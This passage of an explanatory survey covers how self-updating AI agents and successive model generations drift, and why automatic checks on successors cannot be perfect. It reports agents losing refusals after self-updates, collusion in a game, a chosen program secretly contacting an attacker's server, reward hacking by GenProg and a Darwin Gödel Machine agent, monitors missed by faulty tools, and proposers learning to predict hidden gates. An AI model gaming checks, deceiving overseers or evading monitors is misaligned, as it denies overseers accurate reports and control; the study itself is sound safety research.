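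The shrinking was not an error catastrophe, because the share of perfect copies rose as the molecule lost most of what a virus needs. *Viral quasispecies* (Domingo and Perales, 2019) gives an error rate for Qβ of about one in 10,000 symbols copied. At that rate, about 66% of copies of the full RNA would be perfect, compared with 98% for a molecule of 200 symbols.

For their example, Moser and colleagues recommend using the short deadline in each round and occasionally re-testing with a longer one. A re-test with a one-minute deadline would show that the program now solves three tasks instead of six. It would miss this loss if the slow answers took an hour, so the designer needs to know roughly how long a useful answer can take. Moser and colleagues do not establish how fast drift can grow if the source of the updates adapts to the re-test schedule. In a long process, updates that do damage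 just after a re-test would survive longer than those that do damage just before one.

### Correction, comparison, selection and rollback

Error-correcting codes can correct copying errors. The simplest stores every bit three times and takes the majority value. At an error rate of 0.001, two or more of the three copies are wrong only about three times in a million. For a description of 1,000 bits, this raises the chance of a perfect copy from 37% to 99.7%. The repair has to happen in every generation, before a second copy of the same bit becomes wrong. More efficient codes need much less extra storage, but all these codes preserve harmful updates as reliably as good ones.

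Living things had to evolve their own error correction, and *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains a paradox that Eigen noticed in this. A sequence has to stay short without error-correcting enzymes, but a short sequence can't encode those enzymes. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the limit without proofreading at roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols, and notes that proofreading uses energy. Coronaviruses, whose RNA has around 30,000 symbols, have a proofreading system that makes their copying about fifteen times more accurate, according to Domingo and Perales. At one error per 10,000 symbols, only 5% of copies of that length would be perfect, compared with 82% at a fifteenth of that error rate. A program doesn't face this paradox, because its designer can put the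 error correction in the computer or the outer loop, where changes to the program can't damage it.

Comparing each version with the original guards against a series of small losses. Suppose a gate accepts any update that makes the program at most 1% worse than its predecessor, since differences that small could be chance. After 100 such updates, performance could fall to 37% of its original level. If the gate instead allows a loss of at most 1% relative to the original, the total loss can't exceed 1%, at least in whatever the gate measures. In the six-task example, comparison with the original would help only if it also used the longer deadline, because every version has a better time-limited score than the starting program.

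Selection removes faults only if they lower the score, and it works less reliably in small populations. Below the error threshold, an infinite population never loses its best version, but a finite one eventually loses it by chance if faulty versions can't turn back into it. Bull and colleagues identify this as Muller's ratchet, so called because each loss of the best remaining version is permanent. Musso and Feverati found that the expected time before the loss increases by several orders of magnitude once the error rate falls below the threshold. Very small faults can still build up because, as a rule of thumb, selection hardly acts on a disadvantage smaller than one divided by the population size, which is about 0.3% for 300 programs.

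Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can stop the ratchet because the designer doesn't have to wait for chance to restore what was lost. It requires stored versions that successors can't alter and a test that reveals the fault. If the fault persists once it appears, the designer can find the update that caused it by testing the middle version, then the middle of the half that must contain it, and so on. Searching 100 updates this way takes at most seven tests. The designer can then return to the version just before the fault, or remove the bad update and rebuild the rest if later updates don't depend on it.

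Unlike the Self-Taught Optimizer, the Darwin Gödel Machine can go back to earlier versions in its archive, but this can't undo what a faulty version has already done outside the system.

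## Drift measured in language models that update themselves or train one another

The formulas for accumulated error use figures that only experiments can supply, such as how often a self-made change does harm and whether the harm keeps growing. Researchers have measured these in agents that update their own weights or notes, code that a model revises repeatedly, and models that learn from another model's output. Most of the experiments cover only a few generations, and some were designed to make drift likely.

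### Four ways an agent can change itself

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that changes an agent in ways its designer did not intend. An agent can update its model's weights, its memory of past tasks, its tools, or its workflow, which is the sequence of model calls it uses to solve a task. For each kind of update, the researchers took an existing method that agents use to improve at ordinary work and tested the resulting agents for safety. In many of the tests, the agent receives a harmful request that it should refuse, such as a request to write malware.

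To test the effect of changes in weights, the researchers used Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding puzzles, solves them and trains on the results. They compared four Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after this training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models specialise in code, and their refusal rates for malicious code fell much further, from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. Safety fell even when the puzzles contained nothing openly harmful. However, each of the four models already gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests before any self-training.

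Qwen3-Coder-480B, a far more cautious model, initially refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. An agent built on it then worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused only 54.4% of the requests, although the model's weights had not changed. The agent was compared with one that had no notes, so the result doesn't show whether these particular strategies lowered the refusal rate or whether any long passage of coding advice would have done the same.

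An optimiser spent 20 rounds searching for the best workflow, or arrangement of model calls, for coding problems. It settled on making three attempts and picking one. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the picking step tended to pick detailed answers. In one case, it picked a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message saying it had.

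The evidence on tools differs in that the main results include no comparison with an agent that doesn't make tools. Eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be dangerous in the second. For instance, a tool that unpacks archives might later be given an archive built to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in well-known open-source projects and asked models to turn these into tools. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time.

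Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training, told the note-keeping agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and added safety instructions to the workflow's picking step and to the request to package a project.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (smallest base model) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
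| Memory | Refusals of malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools from outside | Refusals to package infected projects | not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |

Every remedy helped, but none of the first three rows returned to its starting level.

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which past records linked some action with success, then gave the agent a new request where that action was wrong. Several leading models chose the wrong action in more than 60% of cases with these records, and never without memory. Because the researchers wrote the records to mislead, the rate measures how easily models follow a bad precedent, not how often they would acquire one. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, an agent did acquire one by itself after it granted an unreasonable refund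 and received a high rating. By round 60, its behaviour on the test requests had suddenly become much worse. However, this was one scenario with ten test requests, so a few changed answers would look like a large decline.

### Tracing a failure to self-updating

A lower average score after updating shows that an agent got worse, but not which failures came from something it had stored. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of Shao's group and compares each self-updating agent with a copy that never updates.

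The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. In each test sequence, it first does five ordinary tasks and receives feedback on whether it completed them, but none on safety. It may rewrite one part of itself, either its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. The researchers then switch off updating and give both the agent and its twin five further tasks, all of which can be done safely. They attribute a failure to self-updating if the agent behaves unsafely, the twin doesn't, and a judging model links the failure to an earlier update with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

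Across three models, the updated agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never did. One agent, for example, had written itself a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default.

The twins' perfect record comes from how the researchers chose the tests. They kept tasks that the twin had completed safely, then rewrote each one up to five times to find a version that only the updated agent would fail. Across all the versions they tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). This comparison is fairer, though it still includes rewrites aimed at making the updated agent fail. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is much smaller than 316 against none. Most of the unsafe behaviour in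 this wider count would probably have occurred without any self-updating.

The method also only partly answers the criticism that prompted it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a twin that never updates shows only the combined effect of all the updates. To attribute a change to a particular update, they would need a twin that differs from the agent in that update alone. For now, they rely on a judging model to make that link, and the judge, Kimi K2.5, was also one of the three models tested.

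Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. On Kimi K2.5 it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs when the agent had updated its tools, because a faulty tool can do harm even when the reasoning looks harmless.

### Rewards that favour the wrong habit

Accurate experience can also mislead an agent if it comes from easier tasks. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had agents choose between answering a mathematics problem directly, which lost them 0.2 points, and using a programming tool, which lost them 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so using the tool on a hard problem raised the expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

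The agents first worked through up to five easy problems, and the record of that work stayed in the prompt during the hard problems that followed. A small Qwen model used the tool on 45.2% of hard problems with no easy problems beforehand and on 24.8% after five. In a version the researchers had trained to use the tool, the rate fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

The decline in tool use that Han and colleagues measured looks more like an early loss that slows down than the tipping point in their title. They place the steepest fall between the second and third easy problem, but in their own figures the largest single drop came earlier for all three Qwen versions. GPT-4.1 mini lost about 11 points after one easy problem and then stayed between 45% and 50%.

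In another experiment, eight agents played three rounds of a game in which each could collude or abstain. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Abstainers kept what they had. When four colluders were needed, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again as agents saw collusion succeed. When six or all eight were needed, early attempts failed and the rate dropped, often to almost zero. The researchers chose these payoffs, so the experiment shows that a contrary incentive can weaken the effect of training within three rounds, but not that such incentives are common.

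Training worked better in a six-round bargaining game, where some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down. The untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1 mini broke their roles more often as the game went on, while a version of Qwen trained to keep to its role rarely did so in any round.

### Code that a model keeps revising

Program code shows successive generations more directly, because each version is the starting point for the next. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten short programs that had passed several analysis tools and expert review. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, with no human check between rounds, and repeated this with four kinds of request, producing 400 versions.

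The early versions averaged 2.1 security flaws, rising to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds, so the increase slowed but did not stop. In one series of requests for faster code, the first revision removed the checks that keep a program within its own memory, and later revisions added faster and more dangerous memory handling. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, compared with 38 for requests to improve security. Part of that difference may reflect the amount of new code, since flaws increased along with complexity.

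Asking for security therefore helped, but it didn't prevent new flaws. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) similarly reports a degradation rate of 28.6% over 96 chains of revisions with GPT-4o, even when the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security. Both experiments used a model that companies have long since replaced, and Shukla and colleagues describe their process, which had no human review, as a worst case.

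Newer models also degrade their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems that grow in three to eight stages. At each stage the agent receives a new requirement and its own code from the stage before, but no tests or record of its earlier reasoning. For example, a search tool for Python files must later handle other languages, so an agent that built in assumptions about Python has to rewrite much of the tool.

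One of their measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions:

```
weight of a function = number of separate routes through it × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of the functions with more than 10 routes / weight of all functions
```

Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 4 routes and 25 lines, and one large function with 20 routes and 100 lines. The small ones weigh 20 each and the large one 200, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If the agent adds the next features to the large function until it has 30 routes and 144 lines, its weight rises to 360 and erosion to 64%.

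Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as that of 473 open-source projects, whose code declined more slowly and less often over time. The comparison of speed is rough because a stage that adds a whole feature may not match one step in a human project. Agents prompted to write clean code started with better code, but it declined just as fast.

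Eroded code can still do what the designer wants, but she first loses the ability to check it by reading and to correct it easily. The code was also often incorrect. Even the best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. The pass rate for the central requirements fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, though the later stages may also be inherently harder.

### Training on another model's output

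When a model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, rare things can disappear. The simplest possible language model only counts words. If a word makes up one in a thousand of the words in such a model's training text, and the model writes 1,000 words for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the line will ever use it.

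Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term model collapse for the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every generation, the models degraded only slightly.

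Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the usual experiment throws away old data at every step, which developers have no reason to do. They compared two procedures. One replaces the training set with new output each time, and the other adds the new output to everything collected so far, including the original human data. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they could calculate the error after n generations, where e is the error after the first:

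```
replacing the data:     e × n
accumulating the data:  e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²), which stays below 1.65 × e
```

After ten generations, the error is ten times that of the first generation if each model's output replaces the earlier training data, but about one and a half times if the output is added to that data. Adding it preserves the original data, and each new batch is a smaller share of the growing collection, so its errors matter less. In experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules, performance likewise worsened when the researchers replaced the data and held up when they accumulated it.

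The drawback of this remedy is that the training set grows with every generation. Later in 2024, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which all the data accumulates but each generation trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, without the runaway loss that replacing the data causes. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues studied a different question and reached a more pessimistic result. In their mathematical model, more training data can stop helping beyond a certain point even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. The two findings are compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting worse from one generation to the next.

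None of this work models a developer who checks a model's output before training on it. Discarding wrong answers to mathematics problems, for example, adds information that the earlier model's output alone did not contain.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit a trait that nobody can see in its training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model that hadn't been given the instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues named this transfer of traits subliminal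 learning.

Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Training on insecure code had made another teacher, a version of GPT-4.1, give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions in nearly 10% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a student whose numbers came from an ordinary teacher.

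The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families. A toy model with two weights shows why a shared starting point matters. Its answer to a number question is the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls is the second weight.

| | Starting weights | Answer to the number question | Weights after learning to answer 2 | Change in love of owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
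| Teacher, after training on owls | (0, 2) | 2 | – | – |
| Student with the teacher's old weights | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | from 0 to 1 |
| Student with other weights | (3, 0) | 3 | (2.5, -0.5) | from 0 to -0.5 |

Both weights count equally in the answer, so training changes them equally. The student with the same starting weights differs from the teacher only because the teacher was trained on owls, so training that student to match the teacher's answers also increases its preference for owls. The other student's answers differ from the teacher's mostly because its first weight is different, and training it to match them happens to move its second weight in the wrong direction.

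Cloud and colleagues prove that if teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step by the student towards the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the questions are about. The theorem doesn't determine how far the student moves, and it may not move at all. The theorem also covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands.

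Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it depends on the few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving these places out of the training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. A designer can't rely on this fragility for safety, since she would first have to suspect a trait she can't see. But she can choose a teacher from a different model family, or test the student directly for traits she doesn't want.

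The result matters for successors because developers often train a new model on the output of a closely related one. As with Thompson's compiler, reading everything that passes from one generation to the next isn't enough to rule out a hidden problem, but here the problem can arise without anyone planting it.

### How many generations the experiments cover

| Experiment | Length | Course of the drift |
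|---|---|---|
| Self-training on coding puzzles | 200 training steps | Gradual decline in safety |
| Customer service agent with a memory | 100 conversations | Stable, then a sudden change by round 60 |
| Tool use after easy problems | 5 problems | Mostly early, then slower |
| Collusion game | 3 rounds | Up or down, depending on the payoffs |
| Security of revised code | 10 revisions | Upwards, more slowly towards the end |
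| Structure of extended code | 3 to 8 stages | Worse in about three quarters of runs |
| Model collapse | 9 generations | Continues if new data replaces old; bounded in theory if data accumulates |
| Subliminal learning | 1 generation | Unknown |

The experiments show no common pattern, and few of them could have shown whether drift eventually stops. Ten revisions are too few to tell a slow rise from one that is about to level off. The 200 training steps are a longer series, but each changes the weights only slightly. Only the work on model collapse includes a proof that the loss stays bounded, and it is for linear regression.

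Most of the experiments also didn't check new versions for safety before adopting them. GPT-4o's revisions became the next version whatever flaws they contained, and the personal assistants kept updates without safety tests. The results are therefore better evidence of how often models make harmful changes than of how many of those changes would pass a competent check. A designer who tests each version and can return to an earlier one should do better, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

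Two surveys describe the wider literature. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) deal mainly with deliberate attacks and warn that an attacker's influence can build up over generations once an agent has stored it. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repair. Researchers often test whether a safeguard blocks an unsafe action, but seldom whether the cause of that action is also gone from the faulty version's descendants or whether the fault returns once the agent resumes learning.

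## What an automatic check can decide about a successor

A designer who tests each successor before it takes over would like her check to be both sound and complete. A sound check never accepts a successor that lacks the required property, and a complete check never rejects one that has it. Mathematicians proved between the 1930s and the 1950s that, for almost any question about behaviour, no automatic check can be both sound and complete for every possible successor. How much this matters depends on whether her check needs to handle every possible successor.

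### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a program will do by reading its text. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the odd numbers and stop at the first one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether it stops, because nobody has found such a number or proved that there isn't one. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year could still stop later.

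In 1936 Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every program and every input. Suppose somebody had written such a program, called `halts`. Then anyone could write the following program, which takes the text of a program p as its input:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes, run forever
    if halts(p, p) = no,  stop
```

Here `halts(p, p)` returns yes if p stops when its input is its own text, and no if it doesn't. When `contrary` is given its own text, it runs forever if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

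### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others don't. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

To see why, suppose the parcel designer had a perfect test for whether a counter program charges the right prices. For any program T and input I, she could write this:

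```
run T on I and ignore the result
then charge the right price for the parcel
```

Suppose a designer had an automatic test that could always decide whether a successor program charges the right prices. She could apply it to a program whose first line runs another program, T, on an input, I, and whose second line charges the right prices. This program charges the right prices exactly when T stops on I, because otherwise it never reaches the second line. Her test would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Some properties, such as never overcharging, hold even for a program that does nothing. For these, she can make the second line overcharge, so the program has the property exactly when T runs forever, and a test for the property would also solve the halting problem.

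The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. It also doesn't contradict the earlier check on the parcel program, in which four comparisons established the price at every weight. That check only had to handle programs that consist of a list of weight limits.

### Programs that use their own text

A gate faces a further problem if a candidate can run the gate on itself. The candidate needs its own complete text for this, and it might seem that no text can contain all of itself and something more. Von Neumann's machine avoided this difficulty by using one description twice, and a sentence can do the same:

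```
Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:
"Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"
```

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out exactly these two lines.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any program can use this trick. His recursion theorem guarantees that for every computable procedure f that turns one program text into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. A programmer can therefore include the line "let `me` be my own complete text" in any program. The program can then print that text, count its letters or pass it to a gate.

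### A candidate that no gate judges correctly

Moser and colleagues, who constructed the example of a rising score and falling performance, use Kleene's theorem to show that no gate can be perfect. Their gate V takes the texts of the current program p and a candidate q, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than p. The proof of their first theorem goes as follows:

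1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Suppose that V always stops and is both sound and complete.
3. By Kleene's theorem, there is a candidate q that works like this:

```
let me = my own complete text
run V on p and me
if V accepts, output 0
if V rejects, output 1
```

4. V always stops, so q does too.
5. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p. V has accepted a candidate that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
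6. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores higher than p. V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

Both decisions contradict the assumption, so no such gate exists. The fourth step is essential. If V ran forever on q, q would also run forever and would not be an improvement. V would therefore have made no mistake, but the designer would never get a decision.

The proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate behaves like the higher-scoring program if V rejects it and like the lower-scoring one if V accepts it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, being better than p is a property of behaviour, and Rice's theorem rules out a perfect test for it. Their proof adds an explicit candidate on which V gives the wrong answer.

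They regard this candidate as the formal counterpart of reward hacking, but the resemblance is loose. The programs that deleted GenProg's target files and the near-coincident polygons from AlphaEvolve got high scores for bad work, whereas the candidate q does good work only when the gate rejects it. The improvement lost by rejecting q is trivial, since the designer could write a one-line program that outputs 1. The theorem proves that every gate makes some mistake, but not that the mistake is serious.

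### Searching for one improvement

A designer may not need a verdict on every candidate, because one good successor is enough. In the second theorem, a searcher receives the current program and the text of a generator that produces a list of candidates. If the list contains an improvement, the searcher must return one. Otherwise it may report that it found nothing. This looks easier than judging every candidate, and Rice's theorem doesn't directly rule out such a searcher.

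Moser and colleagues prove that finding an improvement on p is also impossible if the searcher has to work for every generator. They construct a generator whose first candidate runs the searcher on p and the generator's own text, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns that candidate and 1 otherwise. All the other candidates are copies of p. If the searcher returns the first candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the searcher returns anything else, or nothing, the first candidate outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has missed it.

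### Random, hidden and changing gates

Real gates often involve chance, so Moser and colleagues also consider a gate that flips coins and only has to be right with a probability of at least two thirds. This doesn't help if the gate stops for every sequence of coin flips, because it can then use only a limited number of flips on any candidate. An ordinary program can try all the sequences and take the majority result. With three flips, there are eight sequences. If six of them lead to acceptance, the gate accepts with a probability of 75%, and the ordinary program accepts. That program would always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

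Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to write the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. The protection therefore depends on the proposer, and it can weaken over time, because a proposer that sees which of its candidates the gate accepted can gradually learn to predict the gate. Hiding the checking code did not stop one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents from cheating.

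A gate can also store information from earlier decisions, so its judgement changes over time. Moser and colleagues point out that a gate in any given state is another gate, so some candidate defeats it in that state.

### Limits on time and on the number of candidates

Their third theorem shows how to restore the guarantees. The designer sets three limits: T steps to run each program, T<sub>E</sub> steps to produce each candidate, and a maximum of B candidates. The searcher then does the following:

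1. Run the current program for up to T steps. Its limited score is 1 if it outputs 1 in that time, and 0 otherwise.
2. Produce the next candidate, or skip it if this takes more than T<sub>E</sub> steps.
3. Run the candidate for up to T steps and compute its limited score.
4. Return the candidate if its limited score is higher than the current program's. Otherwise go back to step 2, until B candidates have had their turn.

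With 100 candidates and a limit of a million steps for each run and each production, the programs use at most 201 million steps. The searcher returns a candidate only if its limited score is higher. It never misses such a candidate among the first 100, provided the generator produces all 100 in time.

The self-referential candidate fails here because it runs out of time. It starts by running the searcher, which has to run the candidate for a million steps. That simulated run alone uses up the candidate's own million steps, so its limited score is 0 and the searcher correctly passes it over. If the candidate kept running past its limit, the searcher inside it would eventually finish without finding anything, and the candidate would output 1. The candidate is therefore an improvement by the unlimited score, and the searcher has missed it.

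So the guarantee applies only to the limited score, which can rise while the true score falls, as in the earlier six-task example. The limits can vary, as long as the gate can compute them before the test starts. For example, it can give larger programs more time.

Moser and colleagues extend the third theorem to agents that act in an environment. The environment must have finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The agent's computing time at each step must also be limited. The gate then calculates the expected reward over every possible course of events. Even a modest environment, with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, can have 10<sup>20</sup> such courses. A practical gate would have to use a sample of them, which gives only an estimate of the expected reward.

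### One-sided gates and restricted languages

The first two theorems are worst-case results. For every gate there is some candidate that defeats it, but the theorems say nothing about how often such candidates turn up. They also rule out only the combination of soundness and completeness. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete. A useful sound gate accepts a successor when it can establish the required property and rejects all others, as the validators for compilers do. (Gates that demand a proof also work this way.)

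A designer is usually better off giving up completeness than soundness. If the gate wrongly rejects a successor, the old program keeps running and she only loses an improvement, whereas a fault in a wrongly accepted successor can spread to later generations. She can't learn from the theorems how many good successors a sound gate will reject, so she has to measure that on the kind of successors her process produces.

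She can also restrict the language in which the process writes successors. If every successor of the parcel program must be a list of weight limits and prices, a simple gate can be sound and complete with respect to the price table. It can reject anything in another form, because only such lists count as successors.

Banning endless loops is not enough on its own. In a language where every program stops, a counter program could still do this:

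```
for a parcel of n grams, run T on I for at most n steps
if T has stopped by then, charge £1,000
otherwise, charge the right price
```

Every run of this program ends, but the program overcharges some parcel if and only if T stops on I. No gate can decide, for every T and I, whether the program overcharges a parcel. But if the company accepts only parcels of up to 20 kg, there are only 20,000 possible weights in whole grams, so the gate can test them all.

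The theorems apply only to fully automatic procedures, so they don't cover a check that includes human judgment. Moser and colleagues call this a design lesson rather than a loophole. The person may still judge wrongly, and if she approves whatever passes the automatic tests, her approval adds nothing to them.

### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues from the halting problem that no automatic test can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would harm humans. The paper defines a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The proof takes any program T and input I, and constructs a second program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms humans if T stops. Correctly testing the second program for harm would reveal whether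 T stops on I, which no program can decide for every T and I.

This much amounts to Rice's theorem for the property of causing harm. The title claims more, partly because of how the paper defines containment. A machine counts as containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise, which requires a gate that is both sound and complete. The theorem does not rule out a gate that stops every harmful action along with many harmless ones, and such a gate would contain the machine in the usual sense of the word. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would sacrifice the machine's benefits, but that loss would not make containment impossible. They also concede that approximate tests could reduce the error rate to any level above zero. In a sound gate, all the remaining errors would be rejections of harmless programs.

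*Superintelligence cannot be contained* assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that designers can build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. CSER adds that engineers examine particular programs, and it can be possible to check one program even if no procedure can check them all. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

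This reply is strongest when people write the program. In a process that keeps producing successors, nobody chooses each one individually, and the gate has to handle whatever the process produces. The designer can still choose what form successors may take, but only before the process starts. CSER also grants that complex programs may be impossible to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs as a solution because a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Neither fact rules out a proof about one particular program. CakeML's compiler is written in a general language, and its proof covers every source program it might receive. But nobody has defined harm to humans as precisely as people can define what a compiler should do. The impossibility proof assumes such a definition exists. Without one, even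 a perfect automatic check could not test a successor for harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such tests are with busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping among all machines with the same number of states. In 2021, nobody had determined whether about 40 machines with only five states ever stop. Three years later, an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq. No single method can settle machines of every size, but people can settle particular cases with enough work.

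### Who checks the checker

A correct theorem about a gate doesn't guarantee that the gate's code is correct. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that every verifier needs another verifier to check it, and so on without end. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty one could wrongly approve itself. In practice, the chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that no amount of checking gives complete certainty.

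This argument is independent of Rice's theorem and applies even to questions that a program can decide, such as whether a list is in order. It is a sound argument against claims of certainty. But Yampolskiy goes on to call AI "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", and the regress is no special reason to say this about AI, since it applies equally to a program that prints one line and stops. He also suggests, without proof, that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can control it, by analogy with pairs of quantities in physics that nobody can measure exactly at the same time.

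Yampolskiy's remedy is to raise the probability of correctness as far as the resources one is willing to spend on checking allow. Additional checks help only to the extent that they don't all miss the same errors. It also helps to keep the last checker small. A program that checks each step of a proof can be much simpler than the one that found the proof, so people can examine it more thoroughly. Yampolskiy applies his conclusion to his own paper, saying it is not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is".

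### The claim that general systems can't stay certified

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to successor programs. He considers a fixed rule that turns every program into its next version, and asks whether a program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can answer this for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under the rule.

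He then infers that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a safe program is one that gives an output for every input, and the rule removes every output except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, as anyone who knows the rule can predict. No algorithm can decide whether the current version is safe, but he assumes that this is already known.

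A program whose behaviour never stops changing can still have certified lasting safety if the rule for changing it is restricted. Suppose each new version of the parcel program raises every price by £1. If the first version never charges less than £3, no later version will either. The certificate is possible because the rule allows only one kind of change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have certified lasting safety only once its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. He accepts that restricting the rule can avoid his theorem, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. His definition of a general system requires unrestricted self-modification, so the conflict between generality and certified safety depends largely on that definition.

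He also argues that supervising one AI with another only moves the problem, because the supervisor needs a supervisor too. His theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. He gives reasons why a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it checks, but gives no reason why it must keep changing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer loop, for example, stays fixed while it tests agents that change.

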